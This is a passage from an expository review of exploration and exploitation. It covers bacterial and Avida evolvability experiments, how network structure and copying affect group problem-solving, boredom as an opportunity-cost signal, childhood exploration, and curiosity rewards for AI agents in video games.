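The bacterial lineages had switched through mutations in 84 genes, but one gene came to account for 306 of 520 switches. In 186 of those 306, the bacteria had gained or lost copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene. As switches of this kind became established, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 per cent of lineages per switch.

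The gene produces a protein that breaks down a signalling molecule, which keeps the molecule scarce and stops the cell from making cellulose. When the gene is broken, the molecule builds up and the cell becomes a mat-former. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so one extra seven-letter copy shifts every later group and ruins the protein. Losing the extra copy restores the gene. Gaining two more also restores it, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

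The sequence gains and loses copies when DNA strands briefly separate and rejoin one repeat out of place. More copies give the strands more ways to misalign, so each gain makes further changes more likely. Just before the repeat took over, this gene's rate of reading-frame mutations was three times the original rate. One extra copy raised it another 150-fold, and five extra copies raised it to more than 10,000 times the original rate. The high rate was confined to this gene, so the bacteria avoided the damage that mutators suffer elsewhere in the genome.

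Lineages that inherited the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as lineages that inherited any other mutation. Earlier mutations had also contributed to the first copy's appearance. The gene had already collected 24 of them, each of which had changed the bacteria from one form to the other. Some had damaged the protein, and others had made up for the damage by increasing transcription, the step in which a cell reads a gene to make its product. After all 24, transcription was 30 times its original level, and the researchers found that higher transcription went with more frequent slippage.

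This sequence helps answer the objection that selection cannot favour a future benefit. Each of the 24 mutations spread because it produced a form that did well at the time. Together, they also made the gene more mutable, and competition between lineages could then act on differences in mutability.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers started 32 lineages from bacteria with one extra copy. They made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Every lineage that made the first switch by losing its extra copy failed to switch back and died out. The survivors descended from lineages that had gained copies instead. After ten switches, they had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

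Fast switching also gave the bacteria more time to accumulate other improvements. During the six-day stage, 21 per cent of the switches that used the repeat came with an additional mutation, compared with 6 per cent of other switches. Several of these additional mutations increased fitness, including a pair that together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40 per cent.

### How the pace of change matters

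Barnett and colleagues switched conditions on a fixed schedule, whereas Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, varied the pace of change. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs that perform certain logical tasks get more processing time and so reproduce faster. The study's two environments, A and B, each penalised tasks that the other rewarded.

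They evolved 20 populations under each pattern of change for about 30,000 generations. They then took the most common program in each population and made every possible version with one or two altered instructions, more than three million in all. They counted how many of these versions were perfectly suited to the environment the program was not currently adapted to.

| Pattern of change | Median number of variants suited to the other environment |
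|---|---|
| Always A | 1 |
| Random set of rewarded tasks about every 30 generations | 16 |
| A and B alternate about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| A and B alternate about every 30 generations | 45,803 |

When the environment switched every 30 generations, populations evolved programs close to the boundary between the two designs, so one or two mutations were often enough to cross it. When it switched every 300 generations, higher mutation rates favoured programs that kept working after a mutation, and these produced fewer variants suited to the other environment. When it switched every three generations, lineages did not consistently adapt to either environment before the next switch. Random changes gave the programs no regular pattern to adapt to.

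In a second set of runs, each program's mutation rate could also evolve. Rates started at 0.001 per instruction copied, and the median fell to 0.000007 in constant environment A but only to 0.0009 where the environments alternated every 30 generations. Rates also stayed high when the environments changed at random.

The researchers then moved programs into an environment with 127 new tasks. Descendants of programs from the 30-generation pattern learned to perform a median of 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for programs from the three-generation pattern. Among programs that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate, earlier experience made no clear difference. When the researchers gave those programs the evolved mutation rates, the differences returned.

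The two kinds of evolvability therefore help with different problems. Easy access to old solutions speeds up a return to them, which is closer to exploitation than exploration. A high mutation rate produces variants with no record of success, and it was the high rate that helped in an unfamiliar environment.

Kumawat and colleagues caution that their results may hold only for large populations of asexual, single-celled organisms with high mutation rates. Unlike many organisms, their programs could not sense the environment and adjust to it. The penalties also ruled out generalists that did well in both environments.

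### Adaptation or by-product

Sceptics argue that evolvability is usually a by-product of mutations that spread for other reasons. *Wanted* (2026), a theoretical paper on how organisms regulate variation, restates the dispute as one between direct and indirect selection. Under direct selection, a gene spreads because it benefits its carriers, and any change in evolvability is a side effect. Under indirect selection, the gene spreads because of the variants its carriers' descendants produce. Indirect selection increases variation only when the benefits of useful variants outweigh the harm from harmful ones, and otherwise reduces it.

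Indirect selection works only under restrictive conditions, such as very large populations or high mutation rates, as Wagner (2023) notes in *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*. A mutation that increases both fitness and evolvability can spread without these conditions because of its immediate benefit. Wagner found that such mutations made up 0.39 per cent of all mutations among nearly 8,000 versions of a bacterial protein. After such a mutation, 36 per cent of possible next mutations were beneficial, compared with 21 per cent before it. But the immediate benefit of these mutations was no larger than that of other beneficial mutations. Direct selection therefore did not favour them over the others, and the extra evolvability was a by-product whenever they spread.

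Draghi and Wagner (2009) simulated gene networks and found that changing environments increased evolvability even with recombination. Sceptics had also predicted that recombination would stop evolvability from evolving. The bacterial experiments and the Avida study all used asexual organisms, so they do not test this prediction.

In *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) consider the *Pseudomonas* experiment proof that evolvability is not just a by-product. In the early stages, as the sceptics describe, the mutations that increased transcription spread for their immediate effects. Later, however, lineages with the repeat replaced others because they could keep switching, and in the stricter follow-up, the number of copies grew because lineages with few copies died out. The experiment therefore shows that selection can build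 evolvability, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens. Only one of the four metapopulations evolved a mutable repeat, and the researchers had eliminated every lineage that failed, a regime they call contrived.

They suggest that disease-causing bacteria face something similar when an immune system repeatedly attacks them and only a few cells survive to infect the next host. Many such bacteria have mutation-prone repeats in the genes that affect their contact with the host. Lineages can also compete on evolvability without anyone replacing the losers. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in Lenski's experiment were those with the greatest potential to adapt further. Even so, *Evolvability* (Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues, 2025) lists the extent to which natural selection shapes the production of variation as one of the field's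 open questions.

Selection can favour quick returns to earlier solutions only if the same challenges recur and the same responses still work, much as an agent's learned way of exploring helps only on tasks that resemble its training. Lineages must also differ in how readily they produce those responses, and must compete for long enough that the difference affects which survive. Even these conditions may not be enough. In the simulations in *The variability of evolvability*, whether evolvability increased depended on both the fitness landscape and how the environment changed. On some landscapes, populations found designs that could do well in both environments, so they no longer needed new mutations each time conditions switched.

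## How people copy, collaborate and combine ideas

The bacteria and yeast in these experiments passed useful mutations only to their descendants, whereas people can learn a solution from anyone they can watch or talk to. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) defines culture as the creation and spread of traditions through this kind of social learning.

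Social learning lets a whole group use one member's discovery, but it also makes the members more alike, as happened to the fast learners in March's organisation. A group whose members all use the same solution has fewer starting points for finding a better one. Researchers disagree about when sharing a solution is worth the lost variety, and much of the argument has been about how closely group members should be connected.

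### The benefit and the cost of copying

In *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas*, people made 100 choices in a bandit task, either alone or in groups of five that received information about each other's choices. Each choice scored between 1 and 6 points. People in groups averaged 397 points, compared with 322 for people working alone.

The disadvantage appears when the problem has many local optima. Suppose ten people each start with a random design on a rugged landscape and improve it by hill climbing. The highest peak is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0.6. Each person has a 10 per cent chance of starting on the slopes of the highest peak. If the ten work separately, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent.

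If they all begin by copying the best of the ten starting designs, they all climb the same peak. A good starting design is some evidence of a high peak nearby, so suppose the best one has a 20 per cent chance of being on the right slopes, twice that of a random design. The whole group then has a 20 per cent chance of being on the right slopes, still far below 65 per cent.

| When the group copies | Chance that someone reaches the highest peak | Expected average value at the end |
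|---|---|---|
| Never | 65% | 0.64 |
| At the start | 20% | 0.68 |
| After everyone has finished climbing | 65% | 0.86 |

Early copying slightly raises the group's average but greatly reduces its chance of finding the best design. Late copying is better than early copying on both measures. But real groups seldom know when the search is over, and a group that delays copying does worse in the meantime.

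### Fast and slow networks

One way to delay copying is to limit who can see whose work. In an efficient network, information reaches everyone in few steps. If 100 people can all see each other's work, a new solution can reach everyone in one step. If they form a ring and each sees only their two neighbours, it takes 50 steps to reach the far side.

Lazer and Friedman compared a fully connected network with a locally connected one in a 2007 simulation. Their agents searched a rugged landscape and copied their most successful contacts. Good solutions spread faster in the fully connected network, but agents in the locally connected one found better solutions in the long run.

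Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite with people. They ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 searched for good solutions and shared information through different networks. They chose a problem with features that should have favoured inefficient networks, where information spreads slowly. But people in efficient networks did better, and even explored more. As expected, people who shared information did better on average than people who searched independently.

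Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, obtained both results from a single model. They simulated groups of 100 agents on NK landscapes, where each design had 15 parts. At each of 200 steps, an agent looked at the designs of three or nine contacts. Under the best-member rule, it considered the design with the highest payoff, and under the conformity rule, it considered the most common one. The agent adopted that design if it was better than its own. Otherwise it tried changing one part of its own design and kept the change if it helped.

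On a landscape with a single peak, agents reached the top under every rule, fastest under the best-member rule. On a rugged landscape, groups using the best-member rule improved quickly and then all settled on the same local optimum. Conformist groups whose members looked at only three contacts improved more slowly but ended up with much better designs.

Following the majority can increase exploration because the most common design among an agent's contacts is often no better than the one it already has, so the agent experiments instead of copying. Small samples also help, because they give an unreliable picture of what is popular and make early agreement less likely. Agents that only experimented did worse than the small-sample conformists because they had no way of passing on the good designs they found.

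The best-member rule spreads designs quickly, so it worked better in a slow network, which preserved variety. Conformity already preserves variety and worked better in a fast network, which spread good designs. Conformity did better than the best-member rule in all ten networks that Barkoczi and Galesic tested.

This would explain the dispute if Mason and Watts's players were conformists, and there is some evidence that they were. Each player could see three others, and players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or all three of those others had. Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that they do not know exactly which strategies the players used, but they got the same reversal when they ran their model on the kind of landscape Mason and Watts had used.

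*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* combined a model with online experiments and also found that following others can keep people exploring. It studied bandit problems in which a risky option is the better choice. A person who has bad luck with the risky option may give it up and never learn its true value. If some other people still choose it, a modest tendency to follow them brings that person back to try it again. In the experiments, groups behaved in a way consistent with the model's prediction.

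### Collaboration as well as copying

People also use their contacts to get help with their own unfinished work. In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked readers of his blog to help find a new proof of a theorem, which he had not managed to do alone. After six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments, they had found one. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, give this as an example of what models of copying leave out. If agents can only copy, a group can find only what its members would have found separately.

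Their simulation puts 16 agents on a rugged landscape of cells, each a possible solution. An agent can see the value of the eight cells around it. Every agent also has one of 100 skills, and every cell matches one of those skills. An agent can see cells up to six units away that match its own skill, and when it collaborates, it can also see cells within that distance that match its contacts' skills. It then moves to the best cell it can see. When it copies, it moves to its best contact's position if that is better than anything in view.

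Connections are so useful for collaboration because each contact with a different skill lets an agent see about one more cell. About 104 cells lie within six units of an agent but are not next to it, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of matching a given skill. Each skill, whether the agent's own or a contact's, therefore reveals about one of them. Collaboration adds about two cells to an agent's view in a line, where it has at most two contacts, and about 14 in a fully connected group, where it has 15. An agent on a local optimum is therefore much more likely to see a way off it in a fully connected group.

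Groups that collaborated often found much better solutions than groups that mostly copied. On the rugged landscape, copying made the group's best solution worse than if the same agents had worked alone. But an agent's excellent solution helps the others only if they can copy it. Without copying, average performance was lower, the worst member did worse and inequality rose. A little copying closed most of the gap in average performance, although it took longer.

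Which network did better again depended on how agents used it. The line did better than the fully connected group when agents only copied, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but worse when they always collaborated, as in Mason and Watts's experiments. Akçakır and colleagues found that a highly connected group could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

Their model shows that collaboration could reverse the ranking of networks, but not that it did so in Mason and Watts's experiments. The players' preference for common solutions is more direct evidence, and it supports Barkoczi and Galesic's explanation.

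### Tests with data scientists and route planners

For *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 people with training in statistics for a series of competitions. Participants chose which variables to include in a statistical model to make its predictions accurate. In one trial, they predicted a company's weekly sales using any combination of 14 variables, which gave 16,384 possible models.

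The researchers ran eight trials, seven with groups of 10 and one with groups of 20. In each trial, one group was fully connected and the other formed a ring in which people could see the work of their four nearest neighbours. Both groups had the same problem and the same set of starting models. In each of 15 rounds, participants could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's whole model.

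The fully connected groups did better at first. In the first round, 64 per cent of their members copied the best available model, and the average quality after that round was 69 per cent higher than in the ring groups. But the ring groups found the better model in all eight trials, by 20 per cent on average. If the network made no difference, the chance of one kind of group winning every trial would be 1 in 128. The ring groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did.

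Members of the fully connected groups chose to experiment as often as members of the ring groups, so copying had not discouraged experimentation. But members of the ring groups were working from more varied models, so the same amount of experimenting produced 36 per cent more distinct solutions. By the end, 84 per cent of them had a better model than the best one in the fully connected group.

The rules of the competition made people behave much like Lazer and Friedman's agents. If a change made a model worse, the software restored the previous version, so nobody could work through worse models to reach a better one. Everyone saw four other people's models, but members of the fully connected groups saw the four best in the whole group, which encouraged them to copy the best member. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to represent workplaces that demand constant improvement, and their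 results may not apply where people can pursue an unpromising idea for a while.

Groups can use their connections only some of the time instead of cutting them. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, put people in groups of three and gave each person 17 attempts to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Some saw the other two members' latest routes at every attempt after the first, some only at every third attempt, and some never.

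| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Distinct routes tried per group | Rounds spent close to the shortest route | Share of those rounds that brought an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 18.5% | 2.9% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 8.0% | 7.1% |

The last two columns help explain the result. Bernstein and colleagues counted a player as close when 22 or 23 of the 25 legs of the route were correct and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest route. Players in constant contact were close more often than players with no contact, but were less likely to improve from there. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all rounds in which a player improved a nearly correct route, which was about 0.5 per cent with constant contact, 0.9 per cent with occasional contact and 0.6 per cent with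 none.

Once the researchers had allowed for differences between problems and players, occasional contact was significantly better than constant contact for finding the shortest route, but its advantage over no contact was not statistically significant. On average, occasional contact led to clearly better routes than no contact, and to routes as good as those found with constant contact. The pattern resembles the effect of migration between demes, which speeds up a search most when it is neither too rare nor too frequent.

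In another set of trials, players could reload their own best route with one click. This had much the same effect as constant contact with other people. Average quality rose, but players tried between 20 and 29 per cent fewer distinct routes, evidently because they were copying themselves. The advantage of occasional contact disappeared, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38 or 39 per cent of trials.

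In both simulations and experiments with people, faster communication reduces variety and worsens the final result when participants solve a rugged problem through small improvements and copy the best solution they can see. These results do not support a general rule that groups should communicate less. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks made up of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range connections did better on problems that needed less exploration.

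In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, people searched a virtual landscape for resources that changed over time. Groups did well when their members selectively followed others who were getting high payoffs, but being in a group did not automatically help. The benefit also depended on how quickly conditions changed.

### Combining partial solutions

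The route-planning experiment also showed that people can learn from solutions worse than their own. Players with the best route in their group improved most when they saw the others' routes after a period apart. A worse route may still contain a correct leg that the best one lacks. Leading players had more such legs to borrow when contact was occasional than when it was constant, and they made their routes more similar to the others' in rounds when they could see them.

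Borrowing part of a solution is a form of recombination. It brings together ideas from different people, much as mating in the yeast experiment brought together beneficial mutations from different lineages. People can also choose to keep only the parts that seem useful.

Many inventions can only arise this way because they need earlier inventions as parts. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, built this into a game in which players made virtual totem poles. Players started with six basic resources and could combine up to four items at a time. Some combinations produced simple items such as a stone tool, which players needed to make an axe, which they could then use to cut down trees for logs.

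*Collective minds* (Momennejad, 2022) reviews another experiment by Derex and Boyd, in which groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds. The compounds came in three levels, each building on the one below. In some groups, all six people worked together throughout. Other groups split into three pairs, which exchanged members twice. The divided groups progressed further up the levels.

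The likely reason is that six people in constant contact tend to develop the same line of compounds, while separate pairs can develop different ones. When a member moves to another pair, that pair can combine the two lines. This explanation depends on exchange, because pairs that never met could not use each other's discoveries. But the experiment compared only two arrangements, so it does not show how much separation and exchange each contributed to the advantage.

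Hunter-gatherers often live in small camps and visit or move between them, so their networks partly resemble those of the divided groups. Whiten and colleagues report that studies of the Hadza in Africa and the Ache in South America suggest that both peoples' collective knowledge is structured in significant ways. This makes it plausible that partly connected groups were normal for much of human history. It is weaker evidence that such groups produced more inventions, because the cultures of present-day hunter-gatherers tend to be very stable. The archaeological record shows inventions accumulating over long periods but contains little information about who learned from whom.

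*An Evolutionary Model of Recombination in Social Learning* (Whitaker, Quillien and Zhao, 2026) uses a simulation to separate the effect of combining ideas from the effect of copying them. A population of 200 agents tries to discover a string of nine different digits, such as 504678321. Each agent can remember ten fragments. Its score is the length of the longest correct run of digits in any of its fragments, divided by nine. Agents with higher scores leave more offspring, which inherit their fragments and way of learning.

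Individual learners observe one correct digit at a time and add it to a fragment they already have. In some populations they check each new fragment against the true string and keep it only if it is correct, and in others they keep everything. Social learners take fragments from other agents, preferably successful ones. In some populations they can also join two fragments when one ends with the digit the other starts with, while in the rest they only copy. For example, an agent with 4678 that receives 832 can make 467832, which raises its score from 4/9 to 6/9 in one step. The partner gets the new fragment too.

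Combining fragments made populations learn faster. When individual learners checked their fragments, social learners made up about half the population if they only copied and about 70 per cent if they also combined fragments. Populations with both checking and combining discovered every correct fragment by generation 200, well before the others. When one digit of the true string changed every 100 generations, only these populations recovered well.

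But how much a population eventually knew depended on whether its individual learners checked their fragments, not on combining. Populations that checked came close to a perfect score with either kind of social learner, while those that didn't stopped at about 0.8. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that partly correct fragments spread early and filled the agents' limited memories.

The problem in this simulation is unusually simple. It has one correct answer, an individual learner never observes a wrong digit, and any correct run of digits is valuable on its own, whereas half an invention may be worth nothing. Still, in the model, exchanging fragments can help a population more than copying alone, which fits the divided groups' success in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

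### How improvements accumulate over generations

Cumulative culture arises when learners improve on what they received from others and pass on the improved version. It does not require human intelligence. Whiten and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tracked pairs of homing pigeons over repeated flights, then replaced the more experienced bird in each pair with a new one, and did this several times. The flight paths became more direct from pair to pair, so the birds were passing on what earlier pairs had learned and adding to it.

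A growing body of knowledge also takes longer to learn, which leaves less time for exploring, even if everyone would like to innovate. Suppose a working life is 40 years and mastering each earlier advance takes one year. After 40 advances, a person who tried to learn them all would have no time left to make another. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* models this problem. In the model, if advances also make learning and invention easier, as printing and schools might, cultural complexity grows exponentially at first. It still reaches a limit eventually, because learning always takes some time.

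### How many innovators a group needs

In *Meme and Variations*, an early simulation of cultural evolution by Liane Gabora, agents that only imitated never changed, because there was nothing new to copy. Average performance was best when agents spent about two-thirds of their effort creating and one-third imitating, but the best idea in the group kept improving as the share of creating rose. As in the simulations of networks, the right balance depended on whether the average or the best result mattered more.

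Gabora and Firouzi (2012), in *Society Functions Best with an Intermediate Level of Creativity*, later divided agents into imitators and creators. They placed 1,024 agents on a grid, where each could see its four neighbours. Each action set the positions of six body parts, giving 729 possible actions, some of which scored higher than others. Imitators only copied better actions from their neighbours. Creators invented with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise copied.

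In *The Relationship between Creativity, Imitation, and Cultural Diversity*, Gabora and Leijnen (2013) simulated a population in which some agents, called creators, could invent new actions as well as copy their neighbours. More creators and more frequent invention both increased the variety of ideas, but beyond a certain point the extra variety slowed the spread of good actions. An agent that is inventing does not copy a proven action, so it does not pass that action on to its neighbours. The population reached a high average score soonest when about 40 per cent of agents were creators and they invented at every step. If all the agents were creators, it was best for each to invent only 19 per cent of the time and copy for the rest.

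The exact percentages are not a reliable guide for real organisations. Even within this family of simulations, the best share of time for everyone to spend inventing fell from about two-thirds to less than a fifth when the model and the measure of success changed. The later measure favoured copying because it rewarded a quick rise in the average. The problem was also small and never changed, so variety had no later use. Gabora and Leijnen point out that variety is most valuable when an established solution stops working.

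A real market can suffer from too much imitation. In *Dilution of expertise in the rise and fall of collective innovation*, Duran-Nebreda, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) measured diversity as the share of products that are unique. This share can fall even if the original innovators stay just as productive. If ten designers each make a new game and ten others each copy one, half the games are distinct, but with 90 copiers only a tenth are. Their article for The Conversation, *Innovative products lead to a boom in imitation and often a bust*, describes how the number of designers copying one another diluted creativity in games for Atari consoles before that market collapsed.

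They looked for measurable warning signs of such collapses in three case studies. These cases give the idea some support outside simulations and laboratories. But success attracts overinvestment as well as imitators, so we can't tell from a few markets how much of a collapse imitation caused.

The board game go has a longer record, and closer connections do not seem to have stopped innovation there. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* traces how players' opening moves changed over the centuries. The variety of openings grew greatly as the game became professional in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then dropped sharply after the Second World War. The study concludes that easier access to information, more opponents and advice from programs stronger than any human probably sped up innovation in the digital age. These changes came together,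 so it is unclear which mattered most. Competition may also have helped, because once an opening becomes popular, every player has a reason to look for an answer to it.

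## Boredom and curiosity as signals to try something else

A group can keep exploring because its members know different things. A person working alone needs some other reason to leave an activity that is going well, and boredom may provide it. *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* describes boredom as a measure of how far the current activity falls short in information or reward. If that is right, people should feel most bored when they have nothing left to learn, or when they know of something better to do.

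### A guessing game that people chose to leave

Geana, Wilson and colleagues tested both predictions in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016). In their first experiment, 25 students guessed the next number, between 0 and 100, that a computer would produce, and earned more points for closer guesses. They played 24 games of 30 rounds each and regularly rated how bored they were.

There were three kinds of game. In learnable games, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so players could improve by working out the average. In random games, every number was equally likely and practice didn't help. In known games, the computer showed the number before the player guessed it.

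Players found the known games most boring and the learnable games least boring, with the random games in between. The known games also gave the highest rewards, so failure alone doesn't explain boredom. Boredom rose over time in all three kinds of game. It was lower in games where players' errors changed more from round to round, which the researchers used as a measure of learning.

In the second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked, and the computer then picked a new one at random from the three kinds. Games could run for 100 rounds, but nobody stayed that long. Players stayed longest in the learnable games, although part of their pay depended on their points and they could have earned a perfect score in the known games.

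Geana and colleagues suggest that sampling more games might have helped players recognise and quit random games sooner. But this wouldn't justify leaving a known game, where a player was already earning the maximum. The players seem to have given up earnings for information or for relief from boredom. The experiment can't separate these motives because it didn't include boredom ratings.

The third experiment varied what people expected to do next. Forty students spent 20 minutes on the same two-armed bandit task, knowing what they would do afterwards. Some would watch an entertaining video, some would count the words in an article about mathematical typography, and the rest would play a colour-matching game or do another bandit task. Students who expected the video rated the first task as more boring than did those who expected to count words.

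Students who were more bored explored more, choosing the less familiar arm more often and choosing more randomly. But the video would start at the same time whatever they did, so it gave them no reason to explore within the bandit task. Geana and colleagues suggest that people form a general estimate of how good their alternatives are and use it even where it doesn't apply.

The groups in this experiment had only about ten people each, and the link between boredom and exploration is a correlation. The correlation was significant in games with six free choices but not in games with one, which suggests that bored students were not just careless, since carelessness should have affected both.

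### Boredom as an opportunity cost

An opportunity cost is what a person gives up by not doing something else. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, argue that boredom tracks one such cost, the value of exploring. In their model, the full value of an action is

Q + VOI

where Q is the reward a person expects from it on present knowledge, and VOI is the value of the information it would provide. They approximate the second term as

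VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much the information would improve a later choice, on average. Need is how often the person can expect to face that choice again, with distant occasions counting for less. A person gets bored when the current activity has a lower full value than an alternative.

Their main example shows how an activity can become boring without getting any worse. One arm always gives a reward of 1. The other arm's reward starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at every step, whether or not anyone pulls it. Its expected reward stays at 0, so checking it yields 1 less on average than pulling the first arm. But the longer nobody checks it, the further its reward may have moved, and a player who finds it above 1 can switch to it.

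The table shows the result for a player who checks once and then keeps whichever arm looks better.

| Steps since the changing arm was at 0 | Chance that it now pays more than 1 | Average gain per later pull | Later pulls needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.44 | 3 |
| 8 | 36% | 0.73 | 2 |
| 16 | 40% | 1.17 | 1 |

The steady arm always gives a reward of 1, but the player grows more uncertain about the other arm, so checking it becomes increasingly worthwhile. The model also covers the guessing games. Known and random games both have a VOI of zero, because the player can't learn anything from either that would improve a later guess.

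Agrawal and colleagues explain mental fatigue in a similar way. During rest, the brain replays past experiences, which can improve later decisions without new information. They propose that fatigue tracks the value of resting to replay experiences, while boredom tracks the value of learning something new. They argue against an older theory that mental effort uses up a resource such as glucose. Vision makes some of the brain's largest demands on glucose, they say, so under that theory recognising faces should be more tiring than mental arithmetic.

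The model shows how boredom could be useful, but it does not show that the brain calculates anything like Gain × Need. Its agreement with the results of the guessing games is not an independent test either, because two of its four authors had worked on those experiments and they treated the results as facts the model had to explain.

### More choices left, more exploration

If Need matters, people should explore more when they have more choices left. Robert Wilson and colleagues tested this with the horizon task, which they introduced in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). A player chooses between two arms whose payments vary around different, unknown averages. The player's first four pulls are fixed, for example three of one arm and one of the other, and then the player has either one free choice or six.

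*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains why each person plays both the games with one free choice and the longer games. Some people like uncertain options and others avoid them, and the games with one free choice measure this preference when exploring has no use. If people choose uncertain options more often in the longer games, the increase is a response to the horizon, which is the number of choices left.

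People explore more in the longer games. They choose the less familiar arm more often, which is called directed exploration and resembles the UCB rule's bonus for uncertainty. Their choices also become more random, so they sometimes pick the arm that looks worse, which is called random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that only directed exploration was related to how heavily people discount future rewards. This suggests the two kinds of exploration have partly separate causes.

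Children also adjust their exploration to the number of choices left, though less clearly. In *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration*, children in two samples of about 80 each explored slightly more in the longer games. But they also favoured the more informative arm when they had only one choice left, even if it had given smaller rewards so far. They may have valued the information for its own sake, or they may not have understood why the number of remaining choices mattered.

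Children who reported more unpredictable childhoods chose the informative arm less often. Information is worth less in a changing world, so these children may have sensibly learned to seek it less. But the study measured a correlation, which other differences between the children could explain.

### Childhood as a protected period of exploration

Psychologist Alison Gopnik applies the same reasoning to a whole life. Children know less than adults and have longer to use what they learn, so they have more to gain from exploring. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that this helps explain why human childhood is so long. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, whereas children in foraging societies can't support themselves until at least 15. Because adults feed and protect them, children can try things that bring no immediate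 benefit.

Childhood also largely avoids the conflict between an explorer's interests and the group's, because children use what they learn when they become adults. The caregivers who support children while they learn are mostly relatives.

One experiment Gopnik describes shows how exploring can prevent a lasting mistake. Preschool children and adults chose whether to put blocks on a machine. Some blocks earned a reward and others a penalty, depending on their combination of colour and pattern. For example, black striped blocks earned a penalty, but white striped blocks and black spotted blocks earned a reward.

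After one loss, adults tended to assume that a single feature had caused it. An adult who decided that all black blocks were bad stopped using them and never saw a black spotted block earn a reward. The preschoolers kept trying every kind of block and learned the real rule. A bandit player who always pulls the arm with the best record makes a similar mistake to the adults'.

Animal studies give some support to the idea that protection encourages exploration. Young rats will approach a signal that leads to a shock rather than one that gives no information, which is the opposite of what adult rats do. They are especially likely to do this when their mother is present, and researchers have found a similar effect in preschool children.

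Even so, the children in the block experiment may have explored because they were impulsive, without judging that the information was worth what they gave up to get it. Gopnik accepts that young children are impulsive and poor at planning, but argues that these weaknesses come with a wider search. Adults still do better on most laboratory tasks and at making new tools, which requires choosing a good idea and carrying it out. According to *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, evidence is growing that children explore more than adults, but researchers don't yet know why exploration declines with age.

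### Rewarding a program for learning

Researchers have built a version of curiosity into computer programs by adding an intrinsic reward, which a program earns for novelty, surprise or learning rather than for success at its task. Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two influential versions around 1990. Both include a world model, which predicts what the program will observe after each action.

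In the earlier version, the reward was the size of the world model's error, so the program sought out situations it predicted badly. As it learned to predict them, the error and the reward shrank and the program moved on, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

The scheme fails when part of the world is random. The error there never shrinks, so the program keeps earning a reward without learning anything. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore proposed rewarding improvement:

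reward = prediction error before learning from an observation − prediction error after learning from it

This formula gives no reward for a known guessing game, because the error is already zero. It also gives no reward, on average, for a random game, because the error stays large. It rewards only a learnable game, and only until the player has worked out the average. A program with this reward would leave the known and random games, which the students found more boring.

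Schmidhuber's program used a second network to estimate how reliable the world model's predictions were, and the program's reward was the change in that estimate. He tested it in a world with 100 states, where some reactions were fixed and others random. The error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the program soon concentrated on the states where it could still improve. Schmidhuber (2010) later extended the principle to any search for patterns that are unknown but learnable, and linked it to science, art and humour.

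### Curiosity in video games

Measuring improvement takes a lot of computation in large networks, so later researchers often went back to rewarding error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, with no reward except

‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current screen, a is the agent's action and x′ is the next screen. The function φ reduces a screen to a shorter list of numbers, and f is the world model's prediction of that list. The formula adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual lists.

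The curious agents were trained without the game score, but they still outscored randomly acting agents in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they used the better of two ways of summarising the screen. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent reached 11 different levels. Agents often learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

Burda and colleagues think this worked partly because game designers lead players towards new things as they make progress, so seeking novelty often scores points too. In a few games it didn't, and the curious agents did worse than random ones.

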